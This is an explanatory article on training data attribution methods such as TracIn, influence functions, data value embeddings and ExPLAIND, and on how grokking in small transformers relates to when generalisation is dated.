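# Tracking how training data influence moves through a neural network, and when generalisation begins

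## What is being tracked, and when has a model begun to generalise?

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples shape what a neural network does. Most methods start from a finished network and look for the examples that contributed most to a given output. A smaller group follows the effect of an example during training, step by step and through the separate parts of the network. Early in training, some networks may fit their examples one at a time, and later they may come to rely on structure that the examples share. If the pattern of influence shifts when this happens, measuring influence might reveal when a network begins to generalise, meaning that it gives correct answers on inputs it did not train on.

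### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Small research models have a few hundred thousand parameters, and large language models have billions. A training example is one item of training data, such as an image, a sum or a stretch of text. The network produces an output for the example, and a loss function measures the error in that output as a single number, the loss. Language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which is close to zero when the model is confident and right.

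The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change, with one entry for each parameter. Training moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, over and over. In its simplest form, one training step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Many researchers use an optimiser called AdamW, which works with running averages of the gradients and adds weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero. They also save copies of the parameters at intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint, and anyone who wants to study the course of training afterwards depends on which checkpoints exist.

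### The parts of a transformer

A component is a named part of a network with its own parameters. In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, the components work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running total that later components read from and add to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the effect of one layer as

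h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Attention heads move information between token positions: each head computes how much weight one position should give to another, and copies information accordingly. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately, and often retrieve factual knowledge. Finally, an output layer converts the vector into a score for every possible answer or next token. Because the components add their outputs together, researchers can split the residual stream into one contribution per component.

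Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace an MLP block with many alternative blocks, called experts. A small router with its own parameters scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. The model can therefore have many parameters while using only a fraction of them on each token. An input's pathway is the layer-by-layer list of experts that receive most of its routing weight.

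### Three things that tracking can mean

To say that data moves through a network's components can mean any of the following:

- An example's gradient changes some parameters more than others. This is a fact about updates at particular training steps.
- Certain examples caused a component to form. Without them, an attention head might have taken on another role, or formed later. This is a causal claim about the history of the run.
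- Certain components process an example when the model runs. This is a fact about one checkpoint and one input, and the input need not come from the training data at all.

Training examples can take the same path through a network but affect its parameters differently. An example that the model already answers correctly with near certainty still passes through every layer, but it changes almost nothing because its loss and gradient are close to zero. Two examples that follow the same pathway through a mixture-of-experts model may have gradients that push the shared experts' parameters in opposite directions.

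A record of updates also doesn't establish what caused what. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) scored the contribution of each example, through each parameter, at each training step, but they say the method does not aim at causal explanation. On two image datasets, the scores predicted the effect of changing the training data about as well as TracIn, an older method that compares gradients, and slightly worse than TRAK, another established method, though none of the methods did well.

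The examples that teach a skill may look unlike the inputs on which the model later uses it. In 2024, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and transformers still learned to handle that construction, evidently from related ones. But updates do affect where processing later happens. In gradient routing, a training method that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers let examples of chosen concepts update only a designated region of the network, and the corresponding computation then takes place in that region.

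### Influence as a counterfactual

The causal reading has a clear definition. Train a model on the full dataset, train it again without one example, and compare. For a training example z and some other input z′,

influence of z on z′ = loss on z′ without z − loss on z′ with z

A positive value means the model does worse on z′ when trained without z, so z helped. This procedure is called leave-one-out retraining, and most other definitions of influence either approximate it or depart from it.

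Leave-one-out retraining is impractical at scale because every training example needs its own training run. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used GPT-2-type models, which are tiny by current standards, but they still had five million sentences to score in each sample, which would have required five million runs. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, did use the method on GPT-2 small, and needed 2,550 training runs for just 50 examples.

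The number is that high because a single comparison is not very informative. Two runs on identical data produce different parameters if their random seeds differ, since the seed fixes the starting values and the order of the examples. That difference can easily be larger than the effect of one missing example. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found a correlation close to zero between predicted and measured leave-one-out effects, and a clear signal only after averaging over many seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines an expected leave-one-out score, which averages the effect of removing an example over the randomness of training.

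The definition has another weakness that averaging does not fix. If a dataset holds two near-copies of the same sentence, removing either one changes little because the other has nearly the same effect on training, so both appear unimportant. Removing groups of examples avoids this but no longer isolates the effect of a single example. The definition also compares only two finished models, so it does not show at which training step an example mattered or through which component of the network it acted.

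### Memorisation, generalisation and grokking

Memorisation means fitting the training examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. A network that stored every training sum in a lookup table would score 100% on those sums and fail on all others. A network that had learned to add would score just as well on the training sums, so researchers keep back a test set (some call it a validation set) that the network never trains on. A network generalises when it answers the test examples correctly. Some studies instead treat a low, stable loss on a training example as a sign of memorisation. This is a weaker criterion because a model that has learned the rule will also have a low loss.

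Modular addition has become the standard setting for studying the move from memorisation to generalisation. It works like addition on a clock face. If the clock has 113 positions, 70 + 60 = 130, which wraps round to 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trains on some of them and has to work out the answers for the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 18 comes after 17.

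Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on addition and similar operations. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of the table for training, accuracy on the training examples was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking. The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. For one operation, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On some operations the networks never generalised, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where they only memorised the training examples even with 95% of the table.

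A year later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 for 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. In the trained network, the embedding represents each number as an angle on a circle, using sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. The attention and MLP layers combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. The output layer then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the frequency. The score is largest when c is the correct sum. The network relied on five frequencies. Deleting any of them badly hurt performance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

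Knowing the finished mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training. They calculated a restricted loss, which keeps only the five key frequencies in the network's output, and an excluded loss on the training examples, which removes only those five. From these they divided the run into phases:

- Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400). Training loss and excluded loss both fall, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies.
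- Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Excluded loss rises, which means that the answers to the training sums depend more and more on the new mechanism. Training and test loss stay flat.
- Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). Weight decay strips out what remains of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly drops.

Eichin and colleagues later modified this account, describing a last phase in which the embedding and output layers align around middle layers that have already formed. It is less clear whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). But the famous division run used no weight decay, and Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* that a simple model can grok without it.

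### Dating the start of generalisation

At what point did the network of Nanda and colleagues begin to generalise? The answer depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Approximate epoch |
|---|---|
| The general mechanism starts to form | 1,400 |
| Test loss starts its sudden fall | 9,400 |
| Test accuracy rises to nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| Cleanup of the memorised solution ends | 14,000 |

Suppose some measure of influence changed sharply at epoch 5,000 of this run. The change would give more than 4,000 epochs' warning of generalisation if we date generalisation by test loss, but it would come 3,600 epochs late if we date it by the mechanism. A claim that a signal precedes generalisation therefore means little unless its author says how generalisation is dated.

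Test accuracy is the most common choice, but the thresholds differ between papers. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses the first step at which test accuracy crosses 99%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from 99% accuracy on the training data to 98% on the validation data. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) counts a run as having grokked once test accuracy holds at 98% for three evaluations in a row, but dates the grokking to the first step at 90%. The choice of threshold hardly matters where accuracy rises steeply, but in the division run of 2022, the first signs of improvement and near-perfect accuracy are roughly 900,000 steps apart.

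Accuracy also hides gradual progress, because it measures only whether the correct answer has the highest score. A model could raise the probability of the right sum from 1% to 30% without changing its accuracy if a wrong answer still scored higher. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that grokking has no strict definition and that its abruptness is often partly due to the choice of metric. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises reporting continuous quantities such as loss alongside accuracy. In the division run, however, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so "the fall in test loss" has to mean the fall from that peak.

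Dating generalisation by its mechanism seems to get closest to the thing itself, but a mechanism can be in place without producing correct answers. The model that Gning and Dohmatob analyse shows this exactly. Its inputs contain one feature that gives away the correct label and many noise features that do not. If θ is the model's reliance on the useful feature and ‖w‖ is the overall size of its weights on the noise, then

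test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With θ at 0.8 and ‖w‖ also at 0.8, accuracy is 84%. Halve the noise weights and it becomes 98%, although the model relies on the useful feature no more than before. Learning the feature and reaching a target accuracy are separate events, and the target may never arrive. There is a practical drawback as well. Nanda and colleagues could trace the five frequencies backwards only because they had the finished network to take them from, and they acknowledge that they have no way to predict the moment of transition in advance.

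For language models, the usual evidence of generalisation is a lasting gain on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, across successive checkpoints. The gain has to last because scores fluctuate, and Barez and colleagues recommend comparing runs with different random seeds to see whether a jump is consistent. Benchmark scores may also not improve until after the underlying mechanism has begun to form. In one study that Barez and colleagues review, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appeared before accuracy on a grammar benchmark improved. Some researchers argue that grokking occurs in language-model pretraining, but the standard grokking experiments differ from pretraining in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. According to Barez and colleagues, no study has shown that the quantitative conclusions from those experiments carry over.

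## How is the influence of one training example followed over time and through components?

Tracking methods estimate how much a single training step changed the loss on some other input, then combine the estimates from many steps. Leave-one-out retraining instead compares finished models.

### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model takes one step on a single training example z. Its parameters move by −η · g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the learning rate. If the move is small, the loss on another input z′ changes by roughly the dot product of the move and the gradient of the loss on z′. (To take a dot product, multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.) This gives

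change in loss on z′ ≈ −η × [g(z) · g(z′)]

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step on z also lowers the loss on z′, but when they point in opposite directions, the step raises it. The effect also depends on the gradients' lengths, so it is close to zero if either length is.

The rule is a first-order approximation, so it treats the loss as changing linearly over each step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked it on a 240,000-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978.

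Real training departs from the rule in other ways. In a batch of b examples, each one accounts for only 1/b of the update. With optimisers such as AdamW, an example's effect also depends on earlier batches. Most of the methods below ignore this dependence and treat the model as if it had been trained by plain gradient descent.

### Splitting the effect by component

A dot product has one term for each parameter. Anyone who wants to know where an example acted can group the terms by component and add up each group separately. Take a network with two components, A and B, that have two parameters each, and a learning rate of 0.1:

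| Component | Gradient on z | Gradient on z′ | Dot product | Change in loss on z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | −0.2 |
| B | (0, −1) | (3, 2) | −2 | +0.2 |
| Whole network | (2, 1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 3, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The total influence of z on z′ is zero because the update to A lowers the loss on z′ and the update to B raises it by the same amount. If B had been frozen during this step, the loss on z′ would have fallen by 0.2.

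The accuracy of the split depends on the first-order approximation behind it. Components work on each other's outputs, so changing two of them together can have an effect that can't be attributed to either one alone. The approximation leaves that effect out.

### Adding up the steps

Garima and colleagues turned the one-step rule into a method called TracIn. In its ideal form, it adds up how much the loss on z′ falls each time the model trains on z. If the model trains on one example at a time, the scores of all the training examples sum exactly to the total fall in loss on z′ over the whole of training.

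TracIn credits each near-copy with the improvement that occurred when the model trained on it, so near-copies don't look unimportant, as they do with leave-one-out retraining.

Recalculating every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints i of η(i) × [g(z) · g(z′)], with both gradients taken at checkpoint i

Barez and colleagues point out that using only some checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In the digit network, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. The ideal version assumes training on one example at a time with no momentum, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as unrealistic.

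Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. They ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, which should be high for a mislabelled image because few other images train the network to give the same wrong answer. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two other methods. However, this test used only the network's last layer.

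The rankings also differed between checkpoints. The top-ranked images included more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint, while trucks were more prominent at the 150th. Garima and colleagues suggest that the network learned different classes at different times. Summing over checkpoints hides these differences, just as summing over components hid the opposing effects of A and B.

### Influence within a window of time

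Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, measure influence between any two steps of a run. Imagine a second run that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, but always skips z. At each step, the gap between the two runs is

gap(t) = loss on z′ without z − loss on z′ with z

and the influence of z between steps t1 and t2 is gap(t2) − gap(t1). An example that did all its work early has a large influence in an early window and almost none in a later one, even though the gap itself may persist. The tracker estimates these quantities without the second run. It stores the batches and parameters of the real run, then works backwards through them, correcting at each step for the curvature of the loss.

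For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimates for the whole run had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the results of retraining. Conventional influence functions, which use only the final checkpoint to estimate the effect of removing an example, had correlations of 0.25 to 0.33.

Xu and Wu also describe four patterns of influence over time, which they found by retraining, not with the tracker. They picked 256 training examples, reran each epoch leaving out one of them at a time, and recorded how the loss changed. Effects shrink as a model converges, so they standardised the values within each epoch before looking for trends. For the digit network, 67% of the examples had stable influence, 21% gained influence, 10% lost it and 2.5% fluctuated widely. The proportions varied a lot between datasets. On one table of personal records, 98% of examples were stable for the same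 type of network.

They then used the tracker to compare how examples ranked early and late in training. They describe the correlation between the two rankings as weak, but its strength depends on the data. The rank correlation was 0.18 for the digit network and 0.57 for the same type of network trained on newsgroup posts. Across all the models and datasets, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.78.

Tracking influence over part of training can identify mislabelled examples better than tracking it over the full run. Xu and Wu trained a small image network to tell 1s from 7s after flipping 25 of the training labels. They found an average of 21.8 flipped labels by tracking influence over the whole run, 18.4 using only the first epoch and 23.6 using only the last. None of their experiments involved grokking, so it is unclear whether changes in an example's influence would coincide with a delayed start to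 generalisation.

### What survives until the end of training

TracIn credits an example with the immediate effect of its update, but later updates can wear that effect away. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, therefore consider removing z from one particular step s, leaving every other batch as it was, and comparing the losses at the end of training. They estimate the difference as

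influence of z at step s ≈ η(s) × g(z′) · [product over later steps k of (I − η(k)H(k))] g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient at step s, and g(z′) is the gradient at the end of training. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. H(k) is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters.

With a single parameter, each later step multiplies the remaining effect by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. If ηh is 0.1, about 12% of the effect remains after 20 steps. If the loss is nearly flat, h is close to zero and the effect lasts.

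Every term in the formula except g(z′) depends only on the training run. Wang and colleagues combine these terms into one vector per training example, the data value embedding. Once they have stored the vectors, finding an example's influence on a new input takes one dot product.

When they approximate the Hessian using the gradients in each batch, each later example reduces the influence of an earlier one to the extent that the two examples' gradients are similar. A text about quantum computing therefore keeps its influence unless many more texts on the subject follow it.

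Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a text collection called the Pile. After adjusting for the learning rate, they found three phases. Examples from a very short period at the start had high influence on the final model. Influence then stayed low for a long stretch before rising steadily towards the end.

They tested the practical value of these phases by choosing training batches whose gradients aligned with those of a validation batch. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout training, with less than a fifth of the computation. Limiting it to the opening phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit.

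This supports the phases, but the accuracy of individual scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with actual retraining only on a small network trained on digits by plain gradient descent. They explain the late rise in influence by the fact that less training follows late examples, so these examples keep more of their influence. The rise does not mean that the model learned more from them.

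The same effect can look like a shift from learning shared structure to memorisation. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and looked for the strongest influences on a passage about a military video game, which was itself in the training data. After the first epoch, the strongest influence was a different passage, about the history of war. After the second and third, it was the video game passage itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to timing, because the video game passage had come up during the low-influence stretch of the first epoch.

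### Progress towards the final parameters

All of these methods need a chosen input z′, and it is hard to find inputs that represent everything a language model learns. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use the final parameters θ* as the target instead. A training step that moves the parameters by Δ scores

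‖θ* − θ(t)‖² − ‖θ* − θ(t+1)‖² = 2Δ · (θ* − θ(t)) − ‖Δ‖²

which is the reduction in squared distance to the final model. They divide the score of each step among the examples in its batch. An example gets a negative score if its update leads away from where the run eventually ended.

They applied this to 18 training runs of Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints per run. They looked most closely at a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

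- The average score peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000.
- Up to about step 70,000, only 0–1% of examples had negative scores for most of the time. By the end it was 8–10%.
- In the first half of training, texts about science and computing were common among the lowest 5% of scores. Later they became more common among the highest, while books and literature moved the other way.

The shift from literature to science and computing appeared broadly across model sizes and random seeds, but it is less clear that this reflects what the models were learning. The shift did not appear consistently when Nishida and colleagues calculated TracIn-style scores for the same training texts, using the loss on validation texts from particular subjects.

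The scores also depend on the endpoint. Replacing the final checkpoint with the one at step 140,000 barely changed the rankings, but much earlier endpoints produced very different ones. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, the scores are approximate. On the smallest model, their correlation with exact scores was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late, so they are least reliable early on, when a model changes fastest.

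Distance between parameters is a questionable measure of influence, because parameters can apparently move a long way without a matching change in what the model does. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared two pretraining runs that differed only by a small injection of data. Their final parameters were 44.1% as far apart as those of two runs with different random seeds. Yet a measure based on how much the loss rises along a straight line between two models showed no clear effect of the injection.

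Results from data value embedding and the distance measure seem to conflict over the middle of training, but the two methods measure different quantities. Wang and colleagues found low influence from the early to the middle part of a run, where Nishida and colleagues found the peak. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the learning rate and measured the effect on the final loss, which later examples can erase. Nishida and colleagues did not adjust for the learning rate, and their score depends on how far the parameters are from their final values. If a parameter is 10 units from its final value, a step of 1 unit towards it scores 10² − 9² = 19. From 2 units away, the same step scores 2² − 1² = 3. A peak in either measure is therefore weak evidence about when the model learned something.

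Nishida and colleagues connect their results to benchmark performance. Pythia models make most of their benchmark gains between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and difficult texts and texts about science and computing contribute more in that period than before it. This 90,000-step period is too long to pinpoint when generalisation begins.

### Locating influence in neurons and layers

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, an early experiment, traced training examples to single neurons in a three-layer language model with 12.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. At every step, the researchers recorded how much each example changed each parameter outside the embedding and output layers. They kept only the largest changes and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them.

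One neuron in the last layer changed sharply when the model trained on texts containing a few particular words, including "war". To test the connection with "war", the researchers ablated the neuron, which means they switched it off by setting its weights to zero. In 232 cases the model predicted "war" before the ablation, after it, or both, and the ablation changed the prediction in 56% of them. Usually the model began to predict "war", so the neuron seems to have been suppressing that prediction. The neuron's activity while the model ran had not revealed this role.

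Such clear cases were rare. The method flagged 46 neurons and linked 23 of them to particular words, or 1.92% of the neurons in the MLP blocks. All 23 were in the last layer, and the researchers could not connect training examples to the functions of attention heads. The ablations show only what a neuron does in the trained model. To establish that the "war" texts gave it that role, someone would have to retrain the model without them.

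In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to much larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence functions adjust the gradients for the curvature of the loss before taking their dot product. The approximation used in the paper treats the layers as independent, so the total score again splits into one part per layer.

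Averaged over the 500 most influential training texts for each of 50 test prompts, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, but its distribution differed greatly between prompts. It was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation.

The kind of training text that was most influential also varied by layer. One prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about how economists measure inflation, with "the Consumer Price Index" as the answer. When Grosse and colleagues computed influence using only the upper or lower layers, the top training text contained that phrase. When they used only the middle layers, the top text discussed several other economic indicators but never mentioned the index. This fits the idea that the middle layers hold more of the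 structure that examples share, while the outer layers are more tied to exact wording.

These results show where influence lies in a finished model but not when it got there, and they cover only the MLP blocks. Grosse and colleagues expected their method to miss both the formation of complex circuits and large-scale reorganisations of a model, and they cited the original grokking paper for the reorganisations.

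Later research has filled in some of the gaps and raised doubts about the scores:

- **Attention layers.** Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, fine-tuned language models on data with wrong labels, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and trained again. Scores from early and middle attention layers often worked best, although for one Llama model no choice of layers beat removing examples at random.
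- **Combining layers.** They also found that averaging lets opposite contributions cancel out, as in the example of A and B. Letting each layer vote on which examples to remove often gave better results.
- **Single attention heads.** *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) restricts influence functions to the parameters of one head.
- **Repeatability.** *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating the curvature calculation used by Grosse and colleagues, with the same settings, sometimes gave different results.

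Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring texts are the source of an ability. They removed all the sentences with a certain grammatical feature, or all those that supported a certain fact, and trained a second model without them to confirm that the ability depended on them. Then they checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores for the original model. The top-scoring texts were relevant on average but did not always contain the feature or fact. Reading the top few texts for a prompt, as Grosse and colleagues did, can therefore suggest the source of an ability but not establish it.

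### The cost of keeping records

Tracking requires a separate gradient for each example, not just the average for each batch, and each gradient is as large as the model. The record for the 12.2-million-parameter model took up 882 GB. Its creators estimate that a similar record for GPT-3 would need about 490 exabytes, more than 500 million times as much.

Most methods avoid this by compressing each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves dot products. With this technique, Wang and colleagues needed 171 GB for their Pythia-410M run. Storing fewer checkpoints also saves space but lowers the resolution in time.

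The remaining problem is the amount of computation. Many tools recalculate the gradients for all the training data once the model is trained, and some need another pass to estimate curvature. Wang and colleagues avoid recalculating the gradients by saving them during training. After training, their method processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient version of influence functions that has to recalculate the gradients.

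*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) moves the curvature estimate into training as well. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is a product of the layer's input and the error signal that comes back to its output, both of which training already computes. Traceprop captures both, compresses them and adds them to running curvature statistics. It stores a separate block for each tracked part of the network, so the record can still be split by component.

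Nautiyal measured the extra training time for Traceprop and for the best single-pass setting of LogIX, the software that implements LoGRA:

| Model | Traceprop | LogIX |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.3% | 27.0% |

Traceprop's scores take less computation than those of the method it was compared with, but they are no more informative. On a small transformer, the two methods were equally good at predicting the effects of retraining on different subsets of the data. Traceprop was no better than simpler measures, such as the size of an example's gradient, at finding mislabelled or deliberately planted examples.

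The timings come from short fine-tuning runs with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Nautiyal did not measure the overhead of logging during pretraining, which updates every parameter over a far longer run.

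## Can a prediction be divided exactly among examples, components and training steps?

TracIn treats the loss as changing linearly during each update, so its scores add up only approximately to the actual change in loss. ExPLAIND, which Eichin and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, removes that approximation. It divides the change in a network's output since the start of training into one score for each combination of training step, parameter and training example, plus separate scores for weight decay. These scores add up exactly to the change in output, apart from small numerical errors.

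### Making one step exact

The linear rule is inaccurate because the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and its output is θ². An update moves θ from 3 to 2, so the output falls from 9 to 4, a change of −5. The gradient at the start is 6, so the linear rule predicts a change of −6. The gradient falls to 4 by the end, and its average over the move is 5, which gives the correct change of −5.

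The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees the same result for any smooth function:

output after step s − output before step s = Φ(s) · [θ(s+1) − θ(s)]

Here Φ(s) is the gradient of the output for the chosen input, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. ExPLAIND estimates this average from the gradient at several points on the line, which Eichin and colleagues call integration steps.

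The idea grew out of research on kernel machines. A kernel machine makes a prediction by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up the weighted similarities. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) showed that a network trained by gradient descent behaves roughly this way, if similarity is measured as the dot product of two inputs' gradients, summed over training. The equivalence is exact only for infinitely small training steps.

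In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) made the division exact for steps of ordinary size. Their exact path kernel averages the new input's gradient along each step, as above, but takes each training example's gradient at the start of the step, because that is the gradient the optimiser used. Their main proof covers plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Eichin and colleagues extended the method to AdamW, small batches and learning rates that change during training, and kept a separate score for each parameter.

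### Dividing an AdamW update among examples

To credit the training examples, ExPLAIND has to split each update into one part per example. AdamW makes this harder than plain gradient descent does, because each update uses a running average of past gradients. But that average is a weighted sum, and each batch gradient in it is a sum over examples. The part of the update at step s that comes from training example z is therefore

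u(s, z) = η(s) × [sum over steps i up to s of w(s, i) × g(i, z)] / scale(s)

where g(i, z) is z's share of the batch gradient at step i, or zero if the batch did not contain z. The weight w(s, i) shrinks as step i recedes into the past. In the addition network described below, a gradient still has half its original weight after 34 steps. The scale is AdamW's own adjustment for each parameter, which depends on the size of recent gradients.

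Weight decay contributes a separate part, r(s) = η(s) × λ × θ(s), where λ sets its strength. Substituting both parts into the one-step rule and adding up all the steps gives

final output = initial output − [sum over s and z of Φ(s) · u(s, z)] − [sum over s of Φ(s) · r(s)]

Each dot product has one term per parameter, and a network with several outputs has a separate Φ for each. The basic score for step s, parameter i, training example z and output j is therefore

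score(s, i, z, j) = Φ(s) for output j and parameter i × u(s, z) for parameter i

The same derivation works for the loss, for the gap between two candidate answers, or for the activity of a layer inside the network. Different questions call for different sums:

| Question | Scores to add up |
|---|---|
| How much did a layer affect a prediction at one step? | All training examples, outputs and parameters in the layer |
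| How much did one training example affect a prediction over the whole run? | All steps, outputs and parameters |
| How did one class of data act through a layer at one step? | All examples in the class, outputs and parameters in the layer |

Few people would want the full set of scores. The addition network has roughly 100,000 parameters, 115 outputs and 4,000 training examples, and it trained for 1,939 steps, so a single prediction has about 90 trillion scores. Researchers who need only group totals can get the same totals with far less computation by adding up the training gradients within each group before taking the dot product.

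Eichin and colleagues measure a layer's importance, regardless of direction, by summing the absolute values of its scores for each prediction and output. They take the absolute values after summing over training examples, so examples with opposing effects can still cancel out.

The division among components also depends on a convention. Suppose the output is the product of two parameters, θ₁ × θ₂, and an update moves both from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, but neither change would have had any effect alone. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each parameter gets a score of one half. If θ₁ moved first and θ₂ second, the total would be the same, but θ₂ would get all the credit. The optimiser jumps between settings without passing through the points in between, so nothing in the training run makes the straight line the correct path. ExPLAIND includes the joint effects that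 a linear approximation leaves out, but it has to use a rule to divide them among components.

### Checks on the scores

Eichin and colleagues used their scores to rebuild the predictions of three networks: a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and a larger image network that tells cats from dogs. With 10 integration steps, the rebuilt predictions matched 74.8% of the transformer's decisions and more than 99% of the image networks' decisions. With 100 steps, all decisions matched and the output probabilities were almost identical.

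The theorem already guarantees agreement, so this mainly tests the software and the number of integration steps. The transformer's result with 10 integration steps still indicates that its gradients change a great deal within a single update, so a method that takes one gradient per update could give a misleading account of this network.

Eichin and colleagues pruned the digit classifier to test whether the scores identify parameters that matter. They ranked the parameters by importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer unchanged. They compared this with an established method that removes small weights and retrains the network after each round. When they removed between 70% and 99% of the parameters, the two methods reached similar accuracy, although ExPLAIND involved no retraining. The outputs of the network pruned with ExPLAIND also stayed closer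 to those of the original network.

Some of that closeness is expected, because retraining changes a network's outputs. The experiment also used scores summed over all training examples and steps, so it supports the division among parameters but does not test whether the scores for individual examples or steps are correct.

Recording a full run takes a lot of computing time. Analysing the transformer and one of the image networks took about 20 hours on an H200, a powerful data-centre chip. Anyone who wants to apply ExPLAIND to their own model has to retrain it with recording switched on, according to the software's page on PyPI, a repository of Python packages.

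Leaving out some training steps reduces the computation needed. For a longer run of the digit classifier, discarding the 40% of steps that changed the loss least still gave nearly the right predictions. But that run had only about 100 steps, and ranking them required knowing the effect of each one.

### What happened inside a network that grokked

Eichin and colleagues trained the addition network on 4,000 of the 6,328 possible sums and tested it on sums drawn from the rest. Training accuracy was nearly perfect by about step 800, while test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939, and they stopped the run there.

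The influence of the training data and the influence of weight decay both grew from about step 200, peaked near step 1,700 and then declined. The layers did not all become influential at once:

- **Output layer.** This layer, which the paper calls the decoder, had the most influence while the network was memorising its examples.
- **Middle layers.** The influence of the attention and MLP layers peaked next. A second peak in the output layer followed.
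- **Embedding.** The embedding had little influence until the general mechanism began to form. Its influence then kept rising slightly until the end, while that of every other layer fell.

Weight decay acted mainly on the embedding and the output layer, and it was relatively strongest in the last phase.

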